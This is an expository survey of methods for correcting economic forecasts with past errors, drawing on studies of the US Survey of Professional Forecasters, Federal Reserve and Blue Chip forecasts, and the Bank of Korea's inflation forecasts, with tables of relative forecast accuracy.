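Testing mechanical rules on a working model avoids having to separate past errors from judgement. McAdam and Mestre (2008), in *Is forecasting with large models informative?*, compared different ways of projecting the residuals in a large model of the euro area and some smaller time-series models. They found that simple mechanical adjustments had a significant effect on accuracy whichever model they used. They attribute this to breaks in the trends of the data, which leave the same kind of lasting error in large and small models.

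## Correcting the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with its last error

The forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) are public, so anyone can test a fixed correction on them. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the survey in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. Each quarter, a panel of professional economists forecasts the current quarter and the four after it.

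Liu and Vasnev averaged the panel's forecasts and added a fraction k of the average's previous error, trying values of k from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They did this for the unemployment rate, real GDP, industrial production and consumer price (CPI) inflation from 1969 to the second quarter of 2025, except that the CPI forecasts start in 1981. They measured errors against the statistical agencies' first published figures for each quarter, not later revisions.

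### One quarter ahead

Here, "one quarter ahead" means the quarter after the survey quarter. The table gives relative RMSFEs for the whole period except 2020–22, because errors in the pandemic quarters were so large that adding them to later forecasts made the unemployment forecasts much worse.

| Correction factor | Unemployment | GDP | Industrial production | CPI inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
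| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.23 |
| Estimated each quarter | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Adding half the last error cut the RMSFE by about 15 per cent for three of the four variables. Adding all of it left the RMSFE for those three almost unchanged. For inflation, the best fraction to add was about 0.3, which cut the RMSFE by only 3 per cent, and adding the whole error raised it by 23 per cent.

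The break-even formula reproduces these figures almost exactly. For unbiased errors with an autocorrelation of 0.5, it gives a relative RMSFE of 0.87 for half adjustment and 1.00 for full adjustment. For inflation, an autocorrelation of 0.24 gives 0.97 at k = 0.3 and 1.23 at k = 1. Each column of the table therefore reflects little more than the autocorrelation of the errors, so the ten results that form its smooth curve are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

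The last row uses a factor that Liu and Vasnev re-estimated every quarter from the errors up to that point, leaving out the pandemic. For unemployment, this factor stayed between 0.40 and 0.54 most of the time, so it did as well as a fixed one half. For GDP it did worse than one half, mainly before 2000, when there were few errors to estimate it from. Its relative RMSFE in those years was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for one half, which is consistent with the simulations.

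The gain from adding half the error varied over time:

| Period | Unemployment | GDP | Industrial production | CPI inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1999 (CPI from 1981) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2000–2008 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 2022 to mid-2025 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The rows omit 2009, when unemployment was climbing towards 10 per cent. Over the whole of 2000–2019, the relative RMSFE for unemployment was 0.83, lower than in either of the two shorter periods, so the four quarters of 2009 must have lowered it a good deal.

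From 2022 onward, adding half the last error cut the RMSFE for inflation by 30 per cent, after four decades of almost no improvement. The estimated factor, which was based on data from those decades, cut it by only 12 per cent. But this last period has only 14 quarters, including the four quarters of 2022 that the long sample leaves out.

### Two to four quarters ahead

The gain shrinks quickly as the horizon lengthens. For each variable, the table gives the lowest relative RMSFE that any fixed factor achieved outside 2020–22, with that factor in brackets.

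| Quarters ahead | Unemployment | GDP | Industrial production | CPI inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 (0.5) | 0.85 (0.5) | 0.85 (0.5) | 0.97 (0.3) |
| 2 | 0.93 (0.4) | 0.93 (0.4) | 0.93 (0.4) | 1.00 (0.1) |
| 3 | 0.97 (0.3) | 0.96 (0.3) | 0.95 (0.3) | 0.99 (0.2) |
| 4 | 0.98 (0.2) | 0.99 (0.2) | 0.97 (0.2) | 0.99 (0.1) |

These are the best results in hindsight. A forecaster who had always added half of the last error would have raised the RMSFE four quarters ahead by 2 to 7 per cent, and one who had estimated the factor would have gained nothing.

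After 2022, the correction continued to improve inflation forecasts at every horizon, with best relative RMSFEs of 0.69, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.87. For the other variables, its effect varied erratically with the horizon. Adding half the error to unemployment forecasts cut their RMSFE by 23 per cent three quarters ahead but raised it by 49 per cent four quarters ahead. For industrial production, it cut the RMSFE by 25 per cent four quarters ahead but raised it by 79 per cent two quarters ahead. With only 14 quarters of overlapping forecasts, a few large errors can produce swings like these.

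### What the panel knows in August

All of these results depend on an error that the panel cannot know when it makes the new forecast. The survey follows the release schedule of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021), the BEA releases its first GDP estimate for a quarter at the end of the month after the quarter ends. The questionnaire then goes out, and panellists reply in the middle of the next month.

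Take the survey of August 2024 and its forecast for the fourth quarter. Three GDP forecasts matter:

| Forecast | Made in | First GDP estimate for that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter, the one to correct | August 2024 | End of January 2025 |
| Third quarter, whose error the results above add | May 2024 | End of October 2024 |
| Second quarter, the latest error anyone can observe | February 2024 | End of July 2024 |

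To apply the rule as tested, a forecaster in August would need the third-quarter outcome, which the BEA would not publish for another two and a half months. The August forecast is for the quarter after the survey, which is two quarters after the latest GDP figure. The same problem arises in the two-month forecast of a random walk, where errors for neighbouring dates share a shock but the latest observable error shares none with the error of the new forecast.

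The wait can be longer, as it was for the November 2025 survey. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Slightly Higher Growth in 2025 and 2026* (2025) notes that the federal agencies had not supplied third-quarter figures for most variables. Only interest rates and CPI inflation were available, so the panel projected the quarter that had just ended. A forecaster correcting a GDP forecast for early 2026 would have had to use an error from the second quarter of 2025.

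Liu and Vasnev describe this problem in the September 2026 version of their paper and test two ways around it. The January version reported only the one-quarter results that rely on the unpublished error.

### Using the nowcast instead

In August the panel also forecasts the third quarter, which is already half over. One remedy is to treat this estimate of the current quarter, called a nowcast, as if it were the outcome. Suppose that in May the panel expected unemployment of 4.0 per cent in the third quarter, and in August it expects 4.3. The stand-in for the last error is then 0.3 percentage points, and a forecaster using k = 0.5 adds 0.15 points to the August forecast for the fourth quarter.

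This stand-in is a revision the panel has already made. If panellists carry news fully into their forecasts for later quarters, adding half of the revision again makes the forecast overshoot. The adjustment can help only if they revise too little.

The other remedy is to use the latest observable error, which in August is the error of the February forecast for the second quarter. These are the relative RMSFEs for both remedies, again one quarter ahead and without 2020–22. "Best" means the best of the ten fixed factors.

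| | Nowcast, best | Nowcast, k = 0.5 | Nowcast, k = 1 | Observed error, best | Observed error, k = 0.5 | Observed error, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| GDP | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Industrial production | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| CPI inflation | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.48 |

With the nowcast-based stand-in for the last error, the correction keeps about a third of its gain for unemployment and loses its gain for the other variables. Overcorrecting does less harm than with the true error because the stand-in is smaller. For GDP, the figures imply that its mean square is about half that of the true error. Adding an uninformative quantity of that size would give relative RMSFEs of 1.06 at k = 0.5 and 1.22 at k = 1, close to the 1.05 and 1.20 in the table.

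Correcting with the observed error gives almost no gain at any factor. Estimating the factor didn't help either. It gave 1.07 for unemployment, 1.00 for GDP, 1.05 for industrial production and 1.03 for inflation.

Two of the exceptions come from inflation forecasts after 2022. At the best factor, correcting with the nowcast cut the RMSFE by 13 per cent, and correcting with the observed error cut it by 12 per cent. A forecaster could have had most of these gains at the time with a fixed factor of one half. Estimating the factor instead raised the RMSFE by 2 per cent with the nowcast and by 10 per cent with the observed error, probably because the estimates from earlier data were zero or slightly negative.

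Industrial production is the exception in the other direction. Adding half the last observed error raised the RMSFE by 71 per cent, and adding all of it nearly tripled it. These figures imply that the squared errors the correction added back were, on average, about five times as large as those it was meant to correct. The first of the errors added back came from 2021, when the economy was still recovering from the pandemic.

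### Three explanations for the first result

A lasting bias, misses that fade gradually, or overlap can each produce an autocorrelation of 0.5 between errors in neighbouring quarters, and so the gain of about 15 per cent. But publication lags mean that the last observed error is two quarters old, and at that distance the three causes imply different correlations. With a lasting bias the correlation would stay at 0.5, if half of each miss carried over it would fall to 0.25, and with overlap alone it would be zero. The table compares what each cause implies for a forecaster who adds the observed error with the actual results.

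| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting bias | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Half of each miss carries over | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Overlap only | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| Unemployment, actual | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| GDP, actual | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Industrial production, actual | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| CPI inflation, actual | 1.15 | 1.48 |

The results for GDP and industrial production closely match what overlapping forecasts would produce. Correcting the inflation forecasts did slightly worse than it would have if the errors were uncorrelated, so inflation errors two quarters apart tended to have opposite signs. The result for unemployment falls between those expected from overlapping forecasts and from errors that fade over time.

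The nowcast results give another way to check this. The error of the May forecast for the third quarter is the revision the panel had made by August plus the error of the August nowcast. Only the revision can be used in August. Each part's contribution to the best factor k* is the average of its product with the new forecast's error, divided by the average squared error. The published relative RMSFEs are enough to calculate both contributions to within about 0.03.

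| | Best factor | From the revision already made | From the nowcast's own error | What overlap alone would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GDP | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Industrial production | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| CPI inflation | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The last column assumes that changes in each series are unpredictable. Under that assumption, GDP and industrial production, which the survey records as levels, have the random walk's correlation of 0.5. The errors overlap less for unemployment because panellists already know the rate for the first month of the quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes July's rate in early August, before the survey's deadline, so only the August and September changes affect both errors.

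The survey measures inflation as the rate of change in quarterly average prices. A price rise in September lifts the third-quarter average by a third of its size and the fourth-quarter average by all of it, so it adds to inflation in both quarters. Most surprises, though, affect inflation mainly in one quarter.

Overlap can also explain why the gain fades at longer horizons. The error of a forecast h quarters beyond the survey contains h + 1 quarterly shocks and shares one of them with the last error, so overlap alone gives correlations of 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20 at horizons of one to four quarters. The best factors implied by the results are similar, at 0.52, 0.37, 0.27 and 0.18 for GDP and 0.53, 0.37, 0.30 and 0.16 for industrial production.

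This is an inference from the published figures, not a finding of the paper. The match is very close partly by luck, given the rounding and the simple assumptions. Still, it suggests that most of the autocorrelation in the GDP, industrial production and inflation errors would appear even in good forecasts, and is not something the panel overlooked. For unemployment, about half of the autocorrelation seems to come from the panel revising its forecasts too slowly, and this is the half that the nowcast can recover.

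The real-time results support Liu and Vasnev's recommended default factor of one half for unemployment, if the forecaster uses the nowcast, and for inflation after 2022, but not for GDP or industrial production.

### Who could use the unpublished error

The rule in the first table does work for someone who corrects an old forecast after new data arrive. For example, after the BEA published third-quarter GDP at the end of October 2024, a company still relying on the August survey could calculate the error of the May forecast for the third quarter and add half of it to the August forecast for the fourth.

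A corrected GDP forecast is useful for only about two weeks. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the next questionnaire goes out on the day of the GDP release, replies are due about ten days later, and the results appear about three days after that. A corrected unemployment forecast is useful for closer to six weeks, because the September rate comes out in early October.

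The relative RMSFE is also a weak test for this user because it compares the corrected August forecast with the uncorrected one, and by late October anyone would revise an August forecast after the GDP release. It would be more useful to compare the corrected forecast with the new survey's nowcast, or with a forecast that uses all the data published since August.

Correcting the nowcast avoids the timing problem. When the panel nowcasts the third quarter in August, the error of its May nowcast for the second quarter has been known since the end of July. The errors of the two nowcasts have no news in common, so any correlation between them would show that the panel had missed something. The Philadelphia Fed notes that some users call the nowcast the one-step-ahead forecast, so two studies of "one-step" SPF errors may be about different forecasts. Liu and Vasnev's results start with the forecast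 for the quarter after the current one.

The survey's forecasts for the level of GDP use the base year in force at the time of the survey. When the BEA changes the base year between a forecast and its outcome, the difference between them is mostly a change of units, and last-error adjustment would add it to the next forecast. The Philadelphia Fed believes that surveys before 1990 followed a calendar similar to that of later surveys but is not certain, so nobody can say exactly what the panel knew in the survey's first two decades.

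### Six forecasters of unemployment

The largest gains in the paper come from a smaller exercise with the six panellists who had forecast unemployment in at least 70 of the 80 quarters from 2000 to 2019. Liu and Vasnev filled each panellist's gaps with that panellist's earlier forecasts and measured accuracy from 2006.

| Forecast | MSFE | Relative to the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the six | 0.156 | 1.00 |
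| Average plus half its last error | 0.080 | 0.51 |
| Average plus 0.65 of its last error (best factor in hindsight) | 0.073 | 0.47 |
| Average plus an estimated fraction of its last error | 0.088 | 0.56 |
| Average with estimated weights | 0.161 | 1.03 |
| Estimated weights, plus half the last error | 0.092 | 0.59 |
| Weights and factor estimated together | 0.083 | 0.53 |
| Each forecaster corrected first, then averaged | 0.189 | 1.21 |

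Adding half the last error halved the MSFE and lowered the RMSFE from about 0.40 to 0.28 percentage points. But no forecaster could have achieved this in real time, because the exercise uses the same unpublished error as the first table.

It also overstates the gain for the full panel, whose relative MSFE over 2000–2019 was about 0.69. For the six forecasters' errors, the formula implies a best factor of more than 0.7, well above what overlap alone can produce. Starting the evaluation in 2006 gives more weight to the recession of 2008–09, when unemployment kept rising faster than forecasters had expected. Filling gaps with old forecasts may have added to the effect, since an out-of-date forecast tends to repeat the previous error. But at most an eighth of each panellist's forecasts were missing, and Liu and Vasnev do not expect the results to depend much on how they filled the gaps.

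Weights estimated from past errors usually don't beat a simple average, although in theory they should. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle. Here the weighted average did 3 per cent worse. Correcting it for its last error made it much more accurate than the uncorrected simple average, but the simple average with half its own last error added was still better. Estimating the weights and the correction factor together made the weighted average almost as accurate as the corrected simple average.

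The bottom row of the table shows the result of an alternative method, correcting each forecaster's errors before averaging. Liu and Vasnev based this version on a 2022 paper by Michael Clements about the efficiency of individual forecasters. Its MSFE was 21 per cent higher than that of the simple average, which they attribute to the burden of estimating a separate correction for each person.

The average of six forecasters' errors equals the error of their average forecast, so if every forecaster used the same factor, correcting before averaging would give exactly the same forecast as correcting afterwards. The two can differ only if the corrections vary between forecasters or take another form. With separate estimates, each forecaster's correction also responds to that person's own chance misses, most of which would have cancelled in the average.

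### Earlier work on errors of averaged forecasts

Francis Diebold discussed how an averaged forecast can have autocorrelated errors in his 1988 paper *Serial correlation and the combination of forecasts*. In the January version of their paper, Liu and Vasnev described the autocorrelation in the airline data as a fact that researchers had overlooked for more than fifty years. In the September version, they instead urge researchers to give Diebold's idea proper recognition.

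Coulson and Robins (1993), in *Forecast combination in a dynamic setting*, added past values to the regression that sets the weights of a combined forecast. They found that including the last outcome improved the combination, but including the last forecasts did not. They also found gains from allowing for series with no stable mean.

Their approach is closely related to last-error adjustment, which adds k times the last outcome and subtracts k times the last forecast. The adjustment therefore gives the two equal and opposite weights, while a regression can weight each separately or leave one out. The regression is more flexible but requires estimating more coefficients.

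Liu and Vasnev ran two of these regressions on the six unemployment forecasters. Including the last outcome raised the MSFE by 4 per cent compared with using estimated weights alone. A version in error-correction form, which here means a pull towards a long-run relationship, lowered it by 10 per cent. That made its MSFE 8 per cent lower than the simple average's, whereas adding half the last error made it 49 per cent lower. Both regressions left clear autocorrelation in the errors.

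The comparison favours last-error adjustment more than a real-time test would. A regression for a forecast made in August could use outcomes only up to the second quarter, which is also the quarter the last error comes from. Coulson and Robins had tried the same three methods on the airline data and ranked them in the same order, but the best and worst differed by only about 2 per cent.

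## Using an average of past errors to remove a lasting bias

A forecaster who suspects a lasting bias can add the average error over several past periods, such as the last five years, instead of the last error alone. As with averaging errors after a shift in the mean, this adds less noise than adding the last error but reacts more slowly when the bias changes.

Suppose first that the bias b never changes and that the errors have variance s² and are uncorrelated. The average of m errors then has a chance part with variance s²/m, so

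MSFE with the average added = s² × (1 + 1/m)

Without the correction, the MSFE is b² + s². Adding the average therefore helps whenever the bias is larger than s/√m. That is a full standard deviation for one error but only 0.22 of one for twenty. Adding only a fraction of the average is better still, because the average is itself an uncertain estimate. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and the best fraction here is b²/(b² + s²/m). For b = 0.5 and s = 1, where the uncorrected MSFE is 1.25, the formulas give:

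| Errors averaged | MSFE, full average added | Best fraction | MSFE at best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 1.04 |

Suppose that the bias switches between +0.5 and −0.5. Just after a switch, the average of the last twenty errors is still near the old value, so adding it doubles the bias and raises the MSFE to 2.05. The average takes ten periods to reach zero and start helping again. If the bias switches every twenty periods, the correction gives an MSFE of 1.41, which is worse than making no correction. If it switches every forty, the MSFE is 1.23, which is only slightly better than making no correction. In this example, a bias has to last about twice as long as the window before the average is worth using.

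### Five years of errors in one direction

Correcting forecasts with an average of past errors can go wrong, as American forecasts from the late 1990s show. Schuh (2001), in *An Evaluation of Recent Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, found that year-ahead forecasts of real GDP growth were too low in every year from 1996 to 2000, by about 2 percentage points on average. Over the three decades since 1969, however, the average forecast was unbiased.

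At the end of 2000, adding the average of all errors since 1969 to the growth forecast for 2001 would have left it almost unchanged. Adding the average of the last five errors would have raised it by about 2 percentage points, but the US economy went into recession in March 2001.

Schuh suggests that up to 1 point of the average error may have come from faster productivity growth that forecasters had not noticed. By 2000 many of them had begun to raise their estimates of productivity growth, and therefore their GDP forecasts. Adding the average past error to these higher forecasts would have corrected part of the bias twice.

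### Which figure counts as the outcome

Measuring a bias also requires choosing which version of the outcome to use, because the BEA keeps revising its figures. It publishes three estimates of each quarter in successive months, revises them again in most summers, and every few years makes a benchmark revision that can change the definitions. In 2013, for example, it began to count intellectual property products in GDP, which raised the figures for most past quarters in a way that nobody forecasting in 1971 could have allowed for.

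Dean Croushore, an economist at the University of Richmond, measured how much this matters for the SPF. Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, used the panel's average forecast of inflation over the next year, as measured by the GDP deflator, the price index for everything in GDP. These are the average errors in percentage points, by the outcome he used:

| Outcome | Forecasts made 1971–2018 | Forecasts made 1971–2022 |
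|---|---|---|
| First release | −0.11 | +0.03 |
| Second release | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Third release | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| First annual revision | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| Last release before a benchmark revision | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Data published in January 2025 | −0.10 | +0.04 |

Changing the outcome moves the measured bias by about 0.1 point. Adding four more years of forecasts moves it slightly more. Judging from the figures, first-release errors averaged about +1.6 points in those four years. All twelve averages are within one standard error (about 0.2 points) of zero, so none of them is evidence of a lasting bias.

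For real-time corrections, Croushore compared three ways of measuring past errors, each suited to a different view of what revisions do:

- The "continuously updated" approach uses the latest data available on each date. It makes sense if revisions bring the figures closer to the truth.
- The "benchmark-consistent" approach keeps each forecast with the definitions in force when the forecaster made it. It makes sense if a benchmark revision in effect creates a new variable.
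- The "vintage-specific" approach compares figures that have gone through the same amount of revision, such as first releases with first releases. It makes sense if new and heavily revised figures behave differently.

The choice changes the correction as well as the measured bias. Suppose forecasters expected inflation of 2.0 per cent, the first release was 2.0 and a later revision raised the figure to 2.3. Under the continuously updated approach, the error is now 0.3, which raises the average that the forecaster adds to the next forecast. But if that forecast is also judged against a first release, the outcome will not include a revision and the correction will be too large.

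### Correcting the panel's inflation forecasts

Croushore then corrected the inflation forecast from each survey between the last quarter of 1980 and the last quarter of 2018, using only the data available at the time. He averaged the errors over the previous five or ten years and added the average to the panel's forecast. The uncorrected forecasts had an RMSFE of 0.79 points.

Even if the bias never changes, removing it is harder than the first table in this section suggests. Year-ahead errors overlap, so the twenty errors in a five-year window contain roughly as much information as five independent ones. By the rule above, the bias would have to exceed about 0.45 standard deviations, or 0.35 points, for the full average to help. The errors also come from old forecasts. In any quarter, the latest known error is from a forecast made five quarters earlier, so the forecasts in a five-year window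 are on average about three and a half years old, and those in a ten-year window about six.

The table below gives relative RMSFEs. In the first column of results, he corrected every forecast. In the others, he corrected only after a test had found bias, added only half the average past error, or did both.

| Measure of past errors | Every quarter, in full | After a rejection, in full | Every quarter, half | After a rejection, half |
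|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five-year window** | | | | |
| Continuously updated | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Benchmark-consistent | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Vintage-specific | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| **Ten-year window** | | | | |
| Continuously updated | 1.22 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| Benchmark-consistent | 1.25 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Vintage-specific | 1.17 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.94 |

Correcting every forecast in full made the forecasts worse in all six cases, by 6 to 25 per cent. The ten-year window averages twice as many errors as the five-year one but did worse, as one would expect if the bias kept changing.

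Together, the results for the full and half corrections show how well the average past error predicted the next one. With the five-year window and continuously updated data, they imply that the typical correction was about 0.6 points and that adding about 30% of the correction would have worked best. With the ten-year window, the typical correction was about 0.5 points and had almost no relation to the next error, so the best fraction to add was about zero.

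### Waiting for a test to reject

Correcting a forecast only when there is clear evidence of bias avoids adding noise when the forecasts are sound. Croushore used a test that the economists Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan published in 2016. It checks whether the average error differs from zero in each rolling window. With so many windows, some will look biased by chance, so the test requires the average to be more than about three standard errors from zero, compared with about two in an ordinary test.

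The panel's forecasts failed this test in many windows, even though the average error over the whole period was close to zero. Biases in opposite directions had offset each other. Ericsson, Hood and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts. Standard tests usually detected no bias one quarter ahead, but a method that allows the bias to change over time found large biases that depended on the phase of the business cycle.

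Correcting only after a rejection helped most with the ten-year window, where it cut the relative RMSFE of the vintage-specific correction from 1.17 to 0.95. Adding half the average lowered it to 0.94. The results imply that the best fraction to add was about 0.7 after a rejection, compared with about 0.1 when correcting every quarter. The test therefore identified periods in which the average did predict the next error.

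Even so, the evidence for a gain is weak. The lowest p-value among the table's 24 results is 0.15, so none of the gains is statistically significant. The two best results are also the best of many, and a forecaster in 1980 could not have known which window or measure of past errors would do best. Croushore avoided one form of hindsight by fixing the shrinkage at one half instead of searching for the best value.

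Two companion studies had less success. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Croushore (2025) applied the methods to forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP, but they reduced the RMSFE significantly only when he measured accuracy against the most recent data. *Can You Improve Upon the GDP Forecasts of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore, 2024) tested whether GDP forecasters had overlooked information about monetary policy, and concluded that such oversights are difficult to exploit in real time.

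Croushore's explanation is that when the economy changes, forecasters make a run of similar errors until they understand the change, and then they revise their methods. A test needs several years of errors to establish a bias, and by then the forecasters may have removed it.

### Twelve economic series and eleven interest rates

Kenneth Eva and Fabian Winkler, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied the same question for many more variables in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (2023). They took forecasts of twelve economic variables from the SPF and of eleven interest rates and interest-rate gaps from the Blue Chip survey, mostly looking three quarters ahead. For each variable, they estimated a correction from the first 40 quarters, applied it to the next forecast, and re-estimated it each quarter from all the errors known by then.

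They tried several corrections, including the average of all past errors and an estimated fraction of the last observed error. This makes it possible to compare the two methods without the unpublished error that flattered the earlier SPF results. Eva and Winkler report the change in squared errors, which converts to these relative RMSFEs:

| Variable | Average of past errors added | Fraction of last observed error added |
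|---|---|---|
| Inflation, GDP deflator | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| Inflation, consumer prices | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Real GDP | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Industrial production | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Housing starts | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Yield on Baa corporate bonds | 0.77 | 0.94 |

Adding the average of past errors made the forecasts less accurate for eleven of the twelve economic variables, and the one gain, for industrial production, was under 1 per cent. The 19 per cent loss of accuracy for the GDP deflator is close to Croushore's results for the same price index. Adding a fraction of the last observed error improved the forecasts for four of the twelve variables, but only the gains for the deflator and housing starts were statistically significant. Eva and Winkler attribute isolated successes like these to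 chance because they ran so many tests.

Interest rates are the exception. Correcting for the average error improved forecasts of all eight rates, cutting the MSFE by between 6 and 40 per cent. Rates fell for several decades, and forecasters kept expecting them to fall by less than they did, so the bias kept the same sign long enough to be measured and removed. For the ten-year Treasury yield, adding the last observed error did not help, while correcting for the average error cut the RMSFE by 16 per cent. This is the clearest case in which an average of past errors beats the last error, but the bias lasted much longer than most. When interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the same correction would have lowered forecasts that were already too low.

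For about two decades from around 1990, the average respondent to the University of Michigan's household survey expected more inflation over the next year than the country got, but this bias then vanished. Correcting for the average error would have cut the MSFE by 24 per cent with hindsight, but in real time the reduction was only 3 per cent, because after 2020 inflation rose above what households expected. In a household survey that began in 2013, the same correction raised the MSFE by 10 per cent.

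When Eva and Winkler shortened the estimation window to the latest 40 quarters, the extra noise in the estimates outweighed any benefit from following changes in the bias. They suggest that some of the biases economists have reported may depend on the period or on the state of the economy. If so, a forecaster would have to predict how the bias will change as well as measure its past value.

Farmer (2023), in *Discussion of "A Comprehensive Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation"*, agreed with testing in real time but warned that, with so many models and tests, some of the significant results are almost certainly spurious. Farmer also asked whether the findings would change with final instead of first-release data. Croushore's results suggest that this choice changes the size of the gains or losses but not the overall pattern.

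### Correcting forecasters one at a time

Corrections have done better on the forecasts of individual panellists. Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, took the 50 people who had answered the SPF most often between late 1990 and mid-2017 and corrected their forecasts of growth in consumption, investment and GDP. For each person, he fitted a line relating outcomes to that person's past forecasts and used it to adjust the new forecast:

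corrected forecast = constant + slope × original forecast

If the line's slope is 1, its constant is the person's average error. If the slope is below 1, the line also pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle. For example, with a constant of 0.3 and a slope of 0.5, a growth forecast of 1.0 becomes 0.8 and a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.4.

Clements re-estimated the line before each survey with the first-release data available by then, except that he corrected the first ten forecasts of some panellists with hindsight. The table gives the average absolute error of the corrected forecasts divided by that of the originals.

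| | Consumption | Investment | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter, always corrected | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Current quarter, only after a failed test | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Four quarters ahead, always corrected | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Four quarters ahead, only after a failed test | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Waiting for a test before adjusting made much less difference than in Croushore's exercise, partly because so many forecasters failed the test, including 94 per cent of them for GDP growth four quarters ahead. The adjustments to those GDP forecasts were large, averaging 0.24 points when the average absolute error was 0.40. The least accurate forecasters gained the most from the adjustments.

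Someone who uses the panel's average does not get these gains of 3 to 10 per cent, because much of what the correction removes is noise in individual panellists' forecasts, which averaging also removes. In support of this, Eva and Winkler found that a panellist who was above the panel's average in the last known forecast tended to be too high again, and that correcting for this improved individual forecasts of all 23 variables. But Liu and Vasnev's separate corrections for six panellists made the average less accurate.

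### Forecasts that lean towards the inflation target

A central bank's inflation forecasts can be biased in a more predictable way, because the bank is also responsible for meeting an inflation target. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, studied the bank's half-yearly forecasts from 1999 to 2024. The bank has had a target of 2 per cent since 2016 and aimed for about 3 per cent in most of the years before. Its forecasts for later periods tend to move towards the target, regardless of current inflation.

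On average, the forecasts were too high by only 0.1 to 0.3 points at horizons of zero to three quarters, and none of these biases is significant at the 5 per cent level. But Seong and Lee found that, one quarter and three quarters ahead, the bank forecast too much inflation when inflation was below the target at the time of the forecast, and too little when it was above. The errors were mostly negative in 2013–16 and 2019–20, and positive in 2021–22.

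A bank might lean this way because it trusts its own policy, but a model that always forecasts a return to the old mean would produce the same errors. The bank may also have a reason to prefer biased forecasts. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) notes that if a central bank considers some errors worse than others, even its best forecast can fail the standard tests for bias.

Seong and Lee tried four corrections:

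- The mean-error correction adds the average of the last few errors. They chose the length of the window at each date by what had worked best up to then.
- The autoregression adds a fraction of the last error, with the fraction estimated from past errors. This is last-error adjustment with an estimated k.
- The state-dependent mean-error correction uses separate averages for periods with inflation above and below the target.
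- The state-dependent autoregression uses separate fractions for the same two kinds of period.

For forecasts three quarters ahead, the best window was usually a single error, which makes the mean-error correction the same as adding the whole last error. The relative RMSFEs were:

| Quarters ahead | Autoregression | Mean error | Autoregression, by state | Mean error, by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
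| **2016–2019** | | | | |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 2.14 | 1.05 |
| **2020 to mid-2024** | | | | |
| 0 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.29 |

Seong and Lee conclude that the autoregression was the most reliable of the four. In this table it lowered the RMSFE in three of eight cases, compared with one for the mean-error correction. Its largest reduction was 26 per cent, one quarter ahead in 2016–19. After 2020 it improved only the forecasts for the half-year about to end. Its forecasts three quarters ahead went wrong when inflation started to fall after peaking in late 2022, because the autoregression kept adding the positive errors from the rise.

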